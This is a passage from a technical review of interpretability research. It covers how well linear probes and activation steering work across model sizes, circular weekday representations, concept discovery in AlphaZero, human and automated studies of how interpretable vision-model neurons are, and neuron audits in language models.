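where B is a constant fitted to each family and task. The second term describes how far the probe still is from the best it can do. The 0.5-billion model needed 8,200 labels to cover half the distance from guessing to its best error, and the 72-billion model needed 240. This is harder to put down to knowledge alone. A larger model has longer activation vectors, so the probe has more weights to fit and would normally need more examples. That it needs fewer suggests that the concept stands out more clearly.

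Wu and Wei tested each probe on new examples of the kind it was trained on, so their curves do not show that probes for larger models transfer better to different data. The fitted curves predicted probe results for the next larger model in a family to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

Probes for grammaticality also tend to work better in larger models. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) covers 67 sets of sentences and 25 models. It reports that probes succeeded on 13.4% of the sets for a Pythia model with 14 million parameters and on 94.0% for a Qwen3 model with 14 billion. But improvement can also stop at a fairly small model size. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests whether probes can recover which items a prompt had linked together. The probes were near chance for Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters,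 and scored 65% to 71% for the models with a billion or more.

### Whether the model uses the direction

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test for use, Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of false statements by the average difference between false and true ones, then checked whether the model classified the statements as true. They scored the effect from 0, meaning no change, to 1, meaning the model was as confident as it is for a true statement.

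The directions were learned from statements about cities and tested on statements about Spanish words. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means scored 0.77 and the logistic probe scored 0.13, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they scored 0.58 and 0.55 respectively. The choice of method therefore mattered much more in the smaller model. A study that used only logistic probes could have mistaken the rise from 0.13 to 0.55 for an effect of model size on the concept itself.

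The direction for likely text detected truth poorly in general, but its difference of means still scored 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model. This may be because true statements about Spanish words also tend to be likely. Gurnee and Tegmark ran a narrower test of whether a model uses a representation. They fixed the activation of a single neuron that tracks dates, which changed the decade the model predicted for a song, film or book.

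The length of the steering vector matters when interpreting these experiments. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examined vectors meant to switch a Qwen and a Llama model from one answer to another. As a reference, the experiment copied in, at every layer, the activations the model has when it gives the target answer. This switched the answer on all 64 prompts. Copying them in at only the layer under test had almost no effect. Steering vectors added at that layer achieved 54% of the full effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change in activations. When shortened to the natural length, they achieved less than 2%.

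Steering with a concept vector can therefore control a model's answer without reproducing anything the model does without steering. This is useful in practice but is poor evidence of how the model works. Images from activation maximisation that excite a neuron through an unusual pathway have the same limitation.

### AxBench: detection and steering compared

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on the same 500 concepts, using versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. A language model wrote examples for each concept, and the methods that needed training got 144 examples per concept.

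In the detection test, a method had to distinguish new texts that contained the concept from texts that didn't. Some of the texts without the concept were deliberately difficult, such as a text that used a related word in another sense. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. In the steering test, Gemma answered ordinary instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any of them is 0. Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to choose the best steering strength for each concept and the other half to test it.

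| Method | Detection, both models | Steering, 2 billion | Steering, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (finetuned edit to the activations) | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Finetuning of all parameters | – | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA (finetuning of small added matrices) | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
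| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Each figure is an average over the layers tested. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, as in the example with truth and formality. Training one direction for both tasks closed much of the gap to finetuning. The larger model improved results far more for prompting than for any method that adds a direction.

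The detection scores are less impressive because a classifier that only counted words, without access to the model's activations, scored 0.914. Many of the concepts were therefore recognisable from vocabulary, and the test provides little evidence about abstract ones. Integrated gradients scored 0.426, which is worse than guessing.

Automatic labels for autoencoder features are often wrong or shallow, which may have put the autoencoders at a disadvantage. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the best feature for each concept, detection rose to 0.917, but steering did not improve. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled features with their own supervised procedure and came close to LoRA's steering score on AxBench. So part of the original failure was a failure to find the right features. However, the remedy requires labelled examples, and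 autoencoders were attractive mainly because they did not need them.

*HyperSteer* (2025) also narrows the gap with prompting and finetuning, by training a second network to produce steering vectors, but only on Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measures both steering success and damage to language quality, abilities, safety and reliability. On both models it tested, no steering method was more successful than prompting without also causing more damage.

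### Steering across model sizes

Evidence on how steering changes with model size is less consistent than evidence on readout. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the average effect of steering on the probability of a target word grew about 3.4-fold between Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23. Both figures levelled off from 2.8 billion parameters. The count is not independent evidence, because a concept counted as steerable if a measure of readout passed a threshold. But readout did predict the actual effect of steering closely, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. This need not conflict with AxBench, where the best detectors steered badly, because AxBench compared methods rather than concepts. A concept that is easy to read may be easier to steer, even if the best direction for reading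 it is not the best one for steering.

*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found the opposite trend with size. It scored texts for success, coherence and diversity, and the average score was lower for an OLMo model with 32 billion parameters than for one with 7 billion. The smaller model was significantly better in 8 of 16 combinations of method and dataset, and the larger one in 2. This study scored whole texts, while the other measured a single next word, so larger models could be both easier to push towards a word and easier to push into bad writing, but nobody has yet tested both effects on the same models.

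Steering can also backfire in cases that an average does not show. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which some concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. Spurious biases explained much of the variation in how well steering worked across inputs. For example, a truth vector that also contains some formality could help on one prompt and hurt on another. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that effects in Llama 2 also varied with model size and could reverse between layers.

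### Weekdays and other concepts with several dimensions

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), by Engels and colleagues, found that language models place the days of the week in a circle, in order. In an idealised version, with the days numbered d = 0 to 6 from Monday, each day lies at

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

No single direction can tell all the days apart while keeping their order, but two directions together recover the circle. Along the direction of Monday, for instance, Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62. A researcher who looked for one "day of the week" vector would get a partial answer and might conclude that the model represents the week badly.

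Engels and colleagues also examined whether points between the days on the circle have meaning. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as though the circle represented continuous time.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) concluded in *Spokes, not a Ring* that Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week as seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. When they moved activations in an early layer around the circle in equal steps, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Naming a clock time shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant words such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. On prompts where the answer is an hour, such as when a train leaves, moving the activations along the circle barely changed the predicted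 hour, but moving them in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

A clear geometric pattern can thus mislead, just as a clear picture or a successful probe can. Simple yes-or-no vectors may describe the days of the week better than a continuous circle, although they leave out the order of the days. A curve may still be right for continuous quantities. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) returned to Gurnee and Tegmark's data and fitted curved representations of dates and places in Llama 2 7B. A linear probe can read a date from such a curve quite accurately, so a high R² does not prove that the model stores dates along a straight line.

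### AlphaZero and concepts that people lack

Chess is a good test of whether TCAV's dependence on human examples seriously limits it, because AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person.

Many of AlphaZero's concepts are nevertheless familiar. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained probes on up to 100,000 positions per concept. They took some concept definitions from Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and wrote others themselves. The probes could recover many human concepts at least in part, such as whether a player is in check. Most became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. But as AlphaZero grew stronger, the probes became less accurate at predicting Stockfish's scores for threats and for material, the value of the pieces on the board.

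The number of parameters stayed the same throughout, so size cannot explain the decline. The decline fits the fall that Olah expected past human level. However, the probes measured agreement with Stockfish's formulas, and AlphaZero may have replaced these with better versions of the same ideas.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts without human examples. Their procedure replaces a person's labels with AlphaZero's own preferences:

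1. Find positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, disagree about the best move.
2. Take the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search prefers, and some inferior sequences from the same search.
3. Find a vector v with few large entries that scores the preferred sequence at least as high as the inferior ones at every step t, so that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ, where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations. For plans that avoid something, reverse the inequality.
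4. Train an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the vector, and keep the vector only if this version learns to handle new positions of the same kind.
5. Keep it only if activations from AlphaZero's games can reconstruct it better than activations from human games.

The teaching step removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty step removed another 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 in 1,000. Schut and colleagues turned surviving vectors into puzzles for four of the world's best grandmasters. The grandmasters solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

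| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Every grandmaster improved, but the numbers are small. They solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after. No control group of grandmasters studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the improvement might come from a general feel for AlphaZero's style, or from easier puzzles in the second round. Schut and colleagues did use such a control for the neural network students, which learned much more from positions chosen for the concept than from random ones. They also showed that adding a concept vector to the activations could improve AlphaZero's play on matching puzzles, but only for strategic concepts that people had already labelled, not for the new ones.

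The new concepts often combined old ones. In one puzzle, AlphaZero first provokes a small pawn move, which later makes it worthwhile to give up the queen for two lesser pieces. Grandmasters know both ideas separately. In another, it abandons a promising attack on the king and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), roughly describes this concept as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warns that such labels oversimplify. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes the concepts as "alien, but learnable" and argues that people need new words for what machines represent.

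This shows that a concept vector can be useful even if it has no name, since people can learn the concept from examples instead of a definition. It does not show that people can learn every concept of a superhuman system. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves "alien" for concepts that cannot be translated into human terms at all, and the study was very unlikely to find any because its filter kept only what another network could learn quickly from examples. Some of the rejected vectors were probably noise, but others may have represented concepts too difficult to teach this way. The search also covered only single directions with few large entries, so it would have missed a concept that needs more than one direction, as the weekdays do.

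The method was not tried on language models in this work either. AlphaZero's search supplies pairs of better and worse plans, and AlphaZero plays well enough that its preferred move is a reasonable standard of correctness. Essays and advice have no such standard. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test that would not need one. A person would study a machine's concept and then predict its value on new inputs, and the researcher would compare these predictions with the values the machine assigns. This would measure whether the person has understood the concept, even if nobody can say whether the machine is right to use it.

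## Experiments with human readers of vision models of different sizes

Olah's curve describes how well people can interpret a network, so a direct test is to have many people try. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) defends this approach by arguing that people's judgements of a neuron's interpretability can be measured, even though nobody can give exact conditions for calling a neuron interpretable. The results so far come from image models, and most were obtained with the same simple task.

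### The two-choice task

Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced the task in 2021 to study GoogLeNet. On the right of the screen, a participant sees nine pictures that strongly activate a neuron, and on the left, nine that activate it weakly. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one that activates the neuron strongly and one that activates it weakly. The participant picks the one that better matches the pictures on the right. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The participant does not have to name what the neuron responds to or know what a neuron is.

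A neuron's score is the share of correct answers, and a model's score is the average over its tested neurons. The task has two versions. The 18 reference pictures are real photographs in the natural version and images made by activation maximisation in the synthetic version. The two new pictures are photographs in both.

### Nine models, from GoogLeNet to ConvNeXt-B

Zimmermann and colleagues used the task to compare nine image classifiers, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 differ mainly in width and depth, while ViT-B is a transformer. Two more were versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained with CLIP, a method that matches pictures to captions, on 400 million images instead of about a million. The last was a "robust" ResNet-50, trained to resist tiny pixel changes designed to fool it.

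The experiment covered 767 randomly chosen neurons, about 84 per model, with 30 answers collected for each. More than 1,900 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave 133,310 answers. The results use only the 76,000 answers that passed quality checks, which excluded people who failed obvious questions or answered implausibly fast.

With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model. They did no better with larger models or with models trained on more images. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but it was unrelated to how often participants were right. On the project's web page, Zimmermann and colleagues say that GoogLeNet is still more interpretable than the eight other models. That overstates the result for photographs, because most differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance.

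Synthetic pictures helped participants less than photographs did for all seven models tested with them, and scores with synthetic pictures tended to fall as the models' classification accuracy rose. Participants also had trouble telling when these pictures had helped. Confident answers were more often correct for almost all models with photographs, but for at most two models with synthetic pictures.

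The robust ResNet-50 is an exception to the general finding that the choice of model made no difference. With synthetic pictures, it scored clearly higher than the ordinary ResNet-50 and higher than every other model except GoogLeNet. The two ResNets have the same architecture and number of parameters, so training alone can change how well activation maximisation works. A likely reason is that a robust network has fewer meaningless pixel patterns for the search to exploit.

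### Photographs below the peak

The 80% figure applies to very extreme photographs. The strongly activating one was always among the 200 that activate the neuron most, of the about 1.28 million in ImageNet's training set. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with less extreme pairs, taking the stronger photograph from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the neuron's activations.

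A photograph at the 99th percentile still excites the neuron more than 99% of photographs do, though some 12,800 others excite it more. This small change from the extremes made scores drop sharply. For synthetic pictures, which the researchers tested only on ResNet-50, scores fell nearly to chance. The neurons that were easiest to read at the extremes did not reliably stay easy to read. People had apparently learned what excites a neuron most without learning much about its behaviour elsewhere, a gap that Geirhos and colleagues' theorem allows for.

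The harder test would be unfair if a neuron responded to one thing at its peak and to another below it. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the activations of each of 15 GoogLeNet neurons formed a single smooth hump, with no separate group of extreme values. This only partly answers the objection, because the harder test used other networks and a smooth hump can still contain several kinds of picture. If it does, the top photographs describe the neuron poorly anyway.

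The position of a layer made little difference in most models, but in the two CLIP models later layers scored higher than early ones. The rank correlation between position and score was 0.64 for the CLIP version of ViT-B and 0.26 for the version trained on ImageNet. For ResNet-50, the figures were 0.39 and 0.16. Large-scale training may move the readable neurons to later layers without changing the average score.

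### What nine models can show about size

ConvNeXt-B has 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet. GPT-3 has about 2,000 times as many as ConvNeXt-B, or roughly three more 13-fold increases. Zimmermann and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, which they considered the smallest that would matter in practice, so it could easily have missed a gain or loss of three points. Even an effect that small might matter if it recurred with each 13-fold increase up to the size of GPT-3.

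The models also never differed in size alone. ConvNeXt-B is eight years newer than GoogLeNet and differs from it in nearly every part of its design. The comparison that comes closest to isolating size is between ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50, which has the same layout with wider layers, and it showed no practically relevant difference. The nine models did not include AlexNet, so the experiment does not test Olah's impression that InceptionV1 is easier to read than AlexNet.

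The researchers also chose neurons from different kinds of layer in different models. In GoogLeNet, they used only the last layers of each module. In the other convolutional networks they also included intermediate layers, and in the transformers they used only the MLP layers. If some kinds of layer are easier to interpret than others, these choices affect the comparison between models.

The decline with synthetic pictures is the least certain result, because the usual settings for activation maximisation favour GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by running the search for each neuron until it stopped making progress. They then set the reward for varied pictures as high as they could while the pictures still activated the neuron at least as much as any photograph did. They could not revisit every other choice, so GoogLeNet may still have some advantage.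 They also left out both transformers, so the trend comes from seven convolutional networks. The one published method for transformers relied on adding large amounts of noise during the search, and without the noise the pictures were unintelligible.

### An automated judge and 835 models

Testing every neuron in GoogLeNet alone would take more than 200,000 answers from human participants and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program trained to match human judgements of how similar two images are.

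Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating reference pictures, q⁺ and q⁻ the two new photographs, and s(q, E) the average similarity between a photograph and a set. The estimated probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(α [(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

The first difference is large if the strongly activating photograph resembles the strongly activating references more than the weak ones. The second does the same for the weakly activating photograph. σ is again the logistic function. The constant α, fitted on 5% of the neurons that people had judged, sets the program's confidence. The neuron's score is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

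The automated scores agreed closely with the human ones, with a correlation of 0.98 for model averages and 0.80 for individual neurons. Because the human scores are noisy, even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.82 on the latter. The researchers also used the program to pick 42 very easy and 42 very hard neurons from each of two networks, then tested them on 236 new participants. The participants found the neurons easy or hard as predicted.

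Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 image models. They estimated that doing this with people would have cost over a billion dollars. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet's was the highest. More accurate models tended to score lower, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. But one version of ResNet-50 scored 0.901, almost as high as GoogLeNet's 0.908, although it classified 81% of photographs correctly and GoogLeNet only 69%.

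The study covered 835 models but did not relate their scores to their number of parameters. GoogLeNet's small size alone cannot explain its first place, because MobileNetV3-Small, which has about 2.5 million parameters, and other networks smaller than GoogLeNet all ranked below it.

Most of the variation between models came from their worst neurons. The best neurons scored around 0.95 in every model, while the models with the most uneven scores also had a separate group of neurons that scored close to chance. Low-scoring models therefore still have readable neurons like GoogLeNet's, but they also have more unreadable ones, as one would expect if they store more features in superposition.

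Superposition also predicts that wider layers are easier to read, and on average they were. When the researchers sorted convolutional and linear layers into five groups by width relative to the rest of the network, the correlation between width and score was 0.94. Across individual layers it was only about 0.26, so width is a weak predictor of any one layer's score. Deeper layers also scored higher, and convolutional networks tend to get wider with depth.

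A network can become harder to read without growing. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and scored its readability after each of 100 passes through the data. The score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined while accuracy continued to improve. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complicated ones. The number of parameters and the training photographs stayed the same, so neither can explain the decline. The decline is the opposite of what Olah's curve predicts for a network below human level, at least on this measure.

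However, neurons score higher on this measure when their top photographs look alike, so a simple colour detector does well. Even the untrained network scored above chance, apparently because its neurons responded to colour. A more abstract concept, such as "things people sit on", would score worse even if people could easily recognise it. Scores may therefore fall as accuracy rises partly because neurons respond to more abstract concepts, not because the concepts are harder to understand. The close agreement with human scores does not rule this out, because people were solving the same matching task.

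### Process of elimination, and directions instead of neurons

Another weakness of the two-choice task is that participants can choose correctly without any idea of what excites the neuron, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) demonstrated with a control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. For example, if the weakly activating references all show corn and so does one of the new photographs, the participant can choose the other one.

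To find out how much this helps, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the neuron's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should then have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B, compared with 83% and 80% in the original experiment. Colin and colleagues subtract the new scores as baselines and conclude that the ranking reverses, with ViT-B further above its baseline than ResNet-50.

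The reversal depends on how one makes the correction. As a share of the remaining room for improvement, the gain from the informative pictures was 23 of 40 points (57.5%) for ResNet-50 and 26.4 of 46.4 points (56.9%) for ViT-B, which is practically a tie. The control therefore shows that a three-point difference in the original experiment means very little, but not that the transformer is easier to read.

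Testing single neurons may also put some models at a disadvantage. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) had 481 people do a version of the two-choice task on ResNet-50 and on VGG16, an older and less accurate network with more than five times as many parameters. For each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and split the layer's activations for these photographs into ten directions, using a method related to sparse autoencoders. They tested the direction that was most often the strongest.

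People recognised the pattern more reliably for these directions than for neurons, especially in deeper layers. ResNet-50 was easier to read than VGG16, but only in the tests of directions, because its features are spread over more neurons. As with AlexNet and InceptionV1, the stronger network was also the smaller one. Comparisons based on neurons, including one with 835 models, can therefore partly measure how features are spread over neurons instead of how understandable they are.

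### Pointing and naming in six vision transformers

The main experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* avoids both problems. Colin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the final representation of each of six vision transformers and tested its features instead of neurons. They also replaced the choice between two pictures with other tasks. Participants saw a synthetic picture of a feature and nine photographs that activate it, with heatmaps of where it was active. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph, and others described the feature in their own words.

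A click on a spot of average activation gets a pointing score of 50, and a click on the strongest spot gets 100. The descriptions have two scores. One uses a separate CLIP model to measure how well the words match the photographs, and its baseline for mismatched pairs is 0.19. The other measures how similar people's descriptions of the same feature are to each other. The results use about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

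| Model | How it was trained | Pointing | Description fits photographs | Descriptions agree | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures without labels | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Pictures with captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
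| DINOv2 | Pictures without labels | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it ranked last for pointing and agreement, so a model can evidently seem easier to understand than it is.

Size cannot explain the ranking, because every model except ViT-S is the size of ViT-B. ViT-B has about four times as many parameters as ViT-S, and it scored nearly six points higher for pointing and somewhat higher for agreement, with no difference in how well the descriptions fitted. But its autoencoder also had twice as many features, and two models are too few to show a trend. Colin and colleagues leave open whether the ranking would be the same for larger models.

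Training on captions and training without labels both produced lower scores than training on labelled photographs, so neither captions nor the absence of labels can be the whole cause. The four lower-scoring models also learned from different and generally much larger collections of pictures, and no two models differ only in their data. The test may also have favoured the models trained on labelled photographs, because Colin and colleagues trained the autoencoders on ImageNet photographs and picked the features that mattered most for ImageNet categories. CLIP may have clear features for things that ImageNet rarely shows, such as written text or charts.

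The gap for pointing also depends on the method used to calculate the heatmaps, which are saliency maps for the feature. With a second method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP.

Colin and colleagues tested six models, too few to support their conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs. All six correlations between the readability scores and performance at classifying photographs or dividing them into labelled regions were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, but none was statistically significant. These results are equally compatible with no relationship and with the negative one that Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 models.

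Two properties did follow the ranking. One was locality, or how much a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the picture. Its correlations with the three readability scores were between 0.82 and 0.99. The other was how well the model's broad categories match people's, for example in treating a buffalo as closer to a spider than to grass. Its correlations were about 0.85 on one of two datasets. Agreement with people on finer distinctions, such as which of two butterflies looks more like a third, did not follow the ranking.

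The result for broad categories fits Olah's idea that the kind of concept matters, and it appears among models of nearly the same size. But Colin and colleagues calculated 27 such correlations, each from six models. Six reached significance, when one or two would be expected to by chance. The result for locality is partly built into the test, because the heatmaps used to measure locality also determine which clicks count as correct and which parts of the photographs a description has to match. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar relationship among individual neurons in their nine-model study and found no reliable link between how concentrated a neuron's activity was and how well people could interpret it.

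DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and it scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on pointing. Colin and colleagues take this as a sign that training can make a capable model easier to interpret. The two models also differ in other ways, including their data, so a better test would train the same network with and without the part of the objective that encourages local features, much as Cammarata retrained InceptionV1.

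## Audits of single neurons in language models, 2023 to 2026

Auditors of language models test whether anyone can describe a neuron in words and whether the description predicts what the neuron does, since there are no typical photographs to compare. In 2023, audits at OpenAI and Anthropic found that almost no neurons passed. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the start-up Goodfire reported that most neurons are readable. The audits used different models, tools and definitions of "readable", and any of these differences could explain the change in results.

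### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the audit at OpenAI. They studied the MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and used GPT-4 to describe them:

1. GPT-4 sees passages that excite the neuron, along with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation.
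2. A model that sees only the explanation predicts the neuron's activation at each token of other passages. This is the simulation.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 if the explanation is useless.

Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 9, 0 and 3, and the simulation gives 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The score is 0.94, even though the explanation missed the last token. If the simulation had caught only the last token, the score would be 0.09. Strong activations therefore count for much more than weak ones. The version of the score that gives the highest values also used a mixture of random passages and passages that activate the neuron most, so an explanation could score well just by distinguishing between the two.

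OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, which AI Singapore reposted in 2024, that the vast majority of its explanations, one for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, scored poorly. Cammarata, who started the project, says about 1.7% of the neurons are interpretable by the project's most generous measure. That share corresponds to a cut-off score of about 0.7, since a score of 0.718 is higher than those of roughly 98.5% of the neurons, according to Bau Lab's teaching notes, *Automated Interpretability*. At a correlation of 0.7, the simulation accounts for about half of the variation in a neuron's activation.

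In layer 10 of the model's 48 layers, the average neuron scored 0.147. Bills and colleagues also searched this layer for directions (mixtures of neurons) that were easy to explain, and these averaged 0.718. The search optimised the score, which inflates their average, but the layer evidently had directions that were much easier to describe than its neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

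The audit also compared models of different sizes, and Bau Lab reports that scores "plummet" as the explained model grows. Bills and colleagues suspected that later layers are harder to explain, and larger models have more of them. But a low score can mean that the neuron has no short description, that GPT-4 failed to find it, or that the simulation applied it badly. OpenAI's announcement gives evidence that the tools were partly responsible, since scores rose with a more capable explainer and when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanation. GPT-4's explanations were still worse than human-written ones. Scores also rose when the researchers trained the explained model with a different activation function, which suggests that they depended partly on that model's architecture.

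A high score from GPT-4 did not guarantee a correct explanation either. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked whether a neuron activates on all texts about the stated concept and on no others, and intervened on the neuron to see whether the model uses it to represent that concept. Even the highest-scoring explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

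### A human rater and 512 neurons

A person did the rating for the other result from 2023, so poor explanations by GPT-4 cannot account for it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with only 512 MLP neurons on 100 billion tokens and examined it. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

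*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) compared neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder. One of the researchers rated both without knowing which was which. The rater first formed an interpretation, then scored it out of 14, with up to 3 points for confidence in it, 5 for how well it fitted the activating tokens, 3 for how well it fitted the effect on the model's output, and 3 for how specific it was. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The median autoencoder feature scored 12.

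Bricken and colleagues noticed that many neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by their strongest examples. So they divided the range from zero to a neuron's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled equally from each. This test is stricter than the one Bills and colleagues used. The autoencoder features also did worse in the lower intervals. The sample was small (412 intervals from 162 neurons and features), and one person rated all of it.

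The same work shows that a neuron can have several meanings without any superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which typically only one neuron was active at a time, so features could not overlap, and the neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. There are four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token:

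- If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron turns on for A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. In this example, the choice of which two contexts share the neuron is arbitrary. Cammarata disagrees with the older view mainly about whether the combinations in real models are arbitrary too.

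### Cammarata's count of jobs

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of the model's neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In the one-layer model, ReLU removed negative values, so a neuron had only one. Most recent models use gated neurons, whose activation is a product of two numbers computed from the vector r that enters the MLP:

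a = SiLU(g · r) × (u · r)

g and u are learned weights, and SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU that stays close to zero for negative inputs. The first factor acts as a gate. The second can have either sign, so the neuron can be strongly positive in one context and strongly negative in another. Cammarata counts the positive and negative poles separately, so a neuron that marks legal language when positive and recipes when negative would count as two clean poles. The same neuron would be called polysemantic in a count of whole neurons.

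Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on several choices, including how far down the range of activations to look. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the time. Another responds most strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. If weak activations count, each neuron has several functions, although they are related. When Cammarata looked closely at small samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the poles were not arbitrary mixtures.

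Researchers can also define a "strong" activation in different ways, such as by percentile or by range. Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 10, but 97% of its activations are below 1. A cutoff at the 97th percentile would include activations of 1.5, while a cutoff at half the range would start at 5. Cammarata distrusts a single standard for all neurons and thinks each neuron's range and sparsity deserve more attention.

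Whether a neuron does one thing also depends on what counts as one thing. A neuron that responds to closely related idioms in two languages could be said to have one job or two. The audit tool can also report two jobs where there is one. It reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron, which on closer inspection was often detecting that the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the text before the activation.

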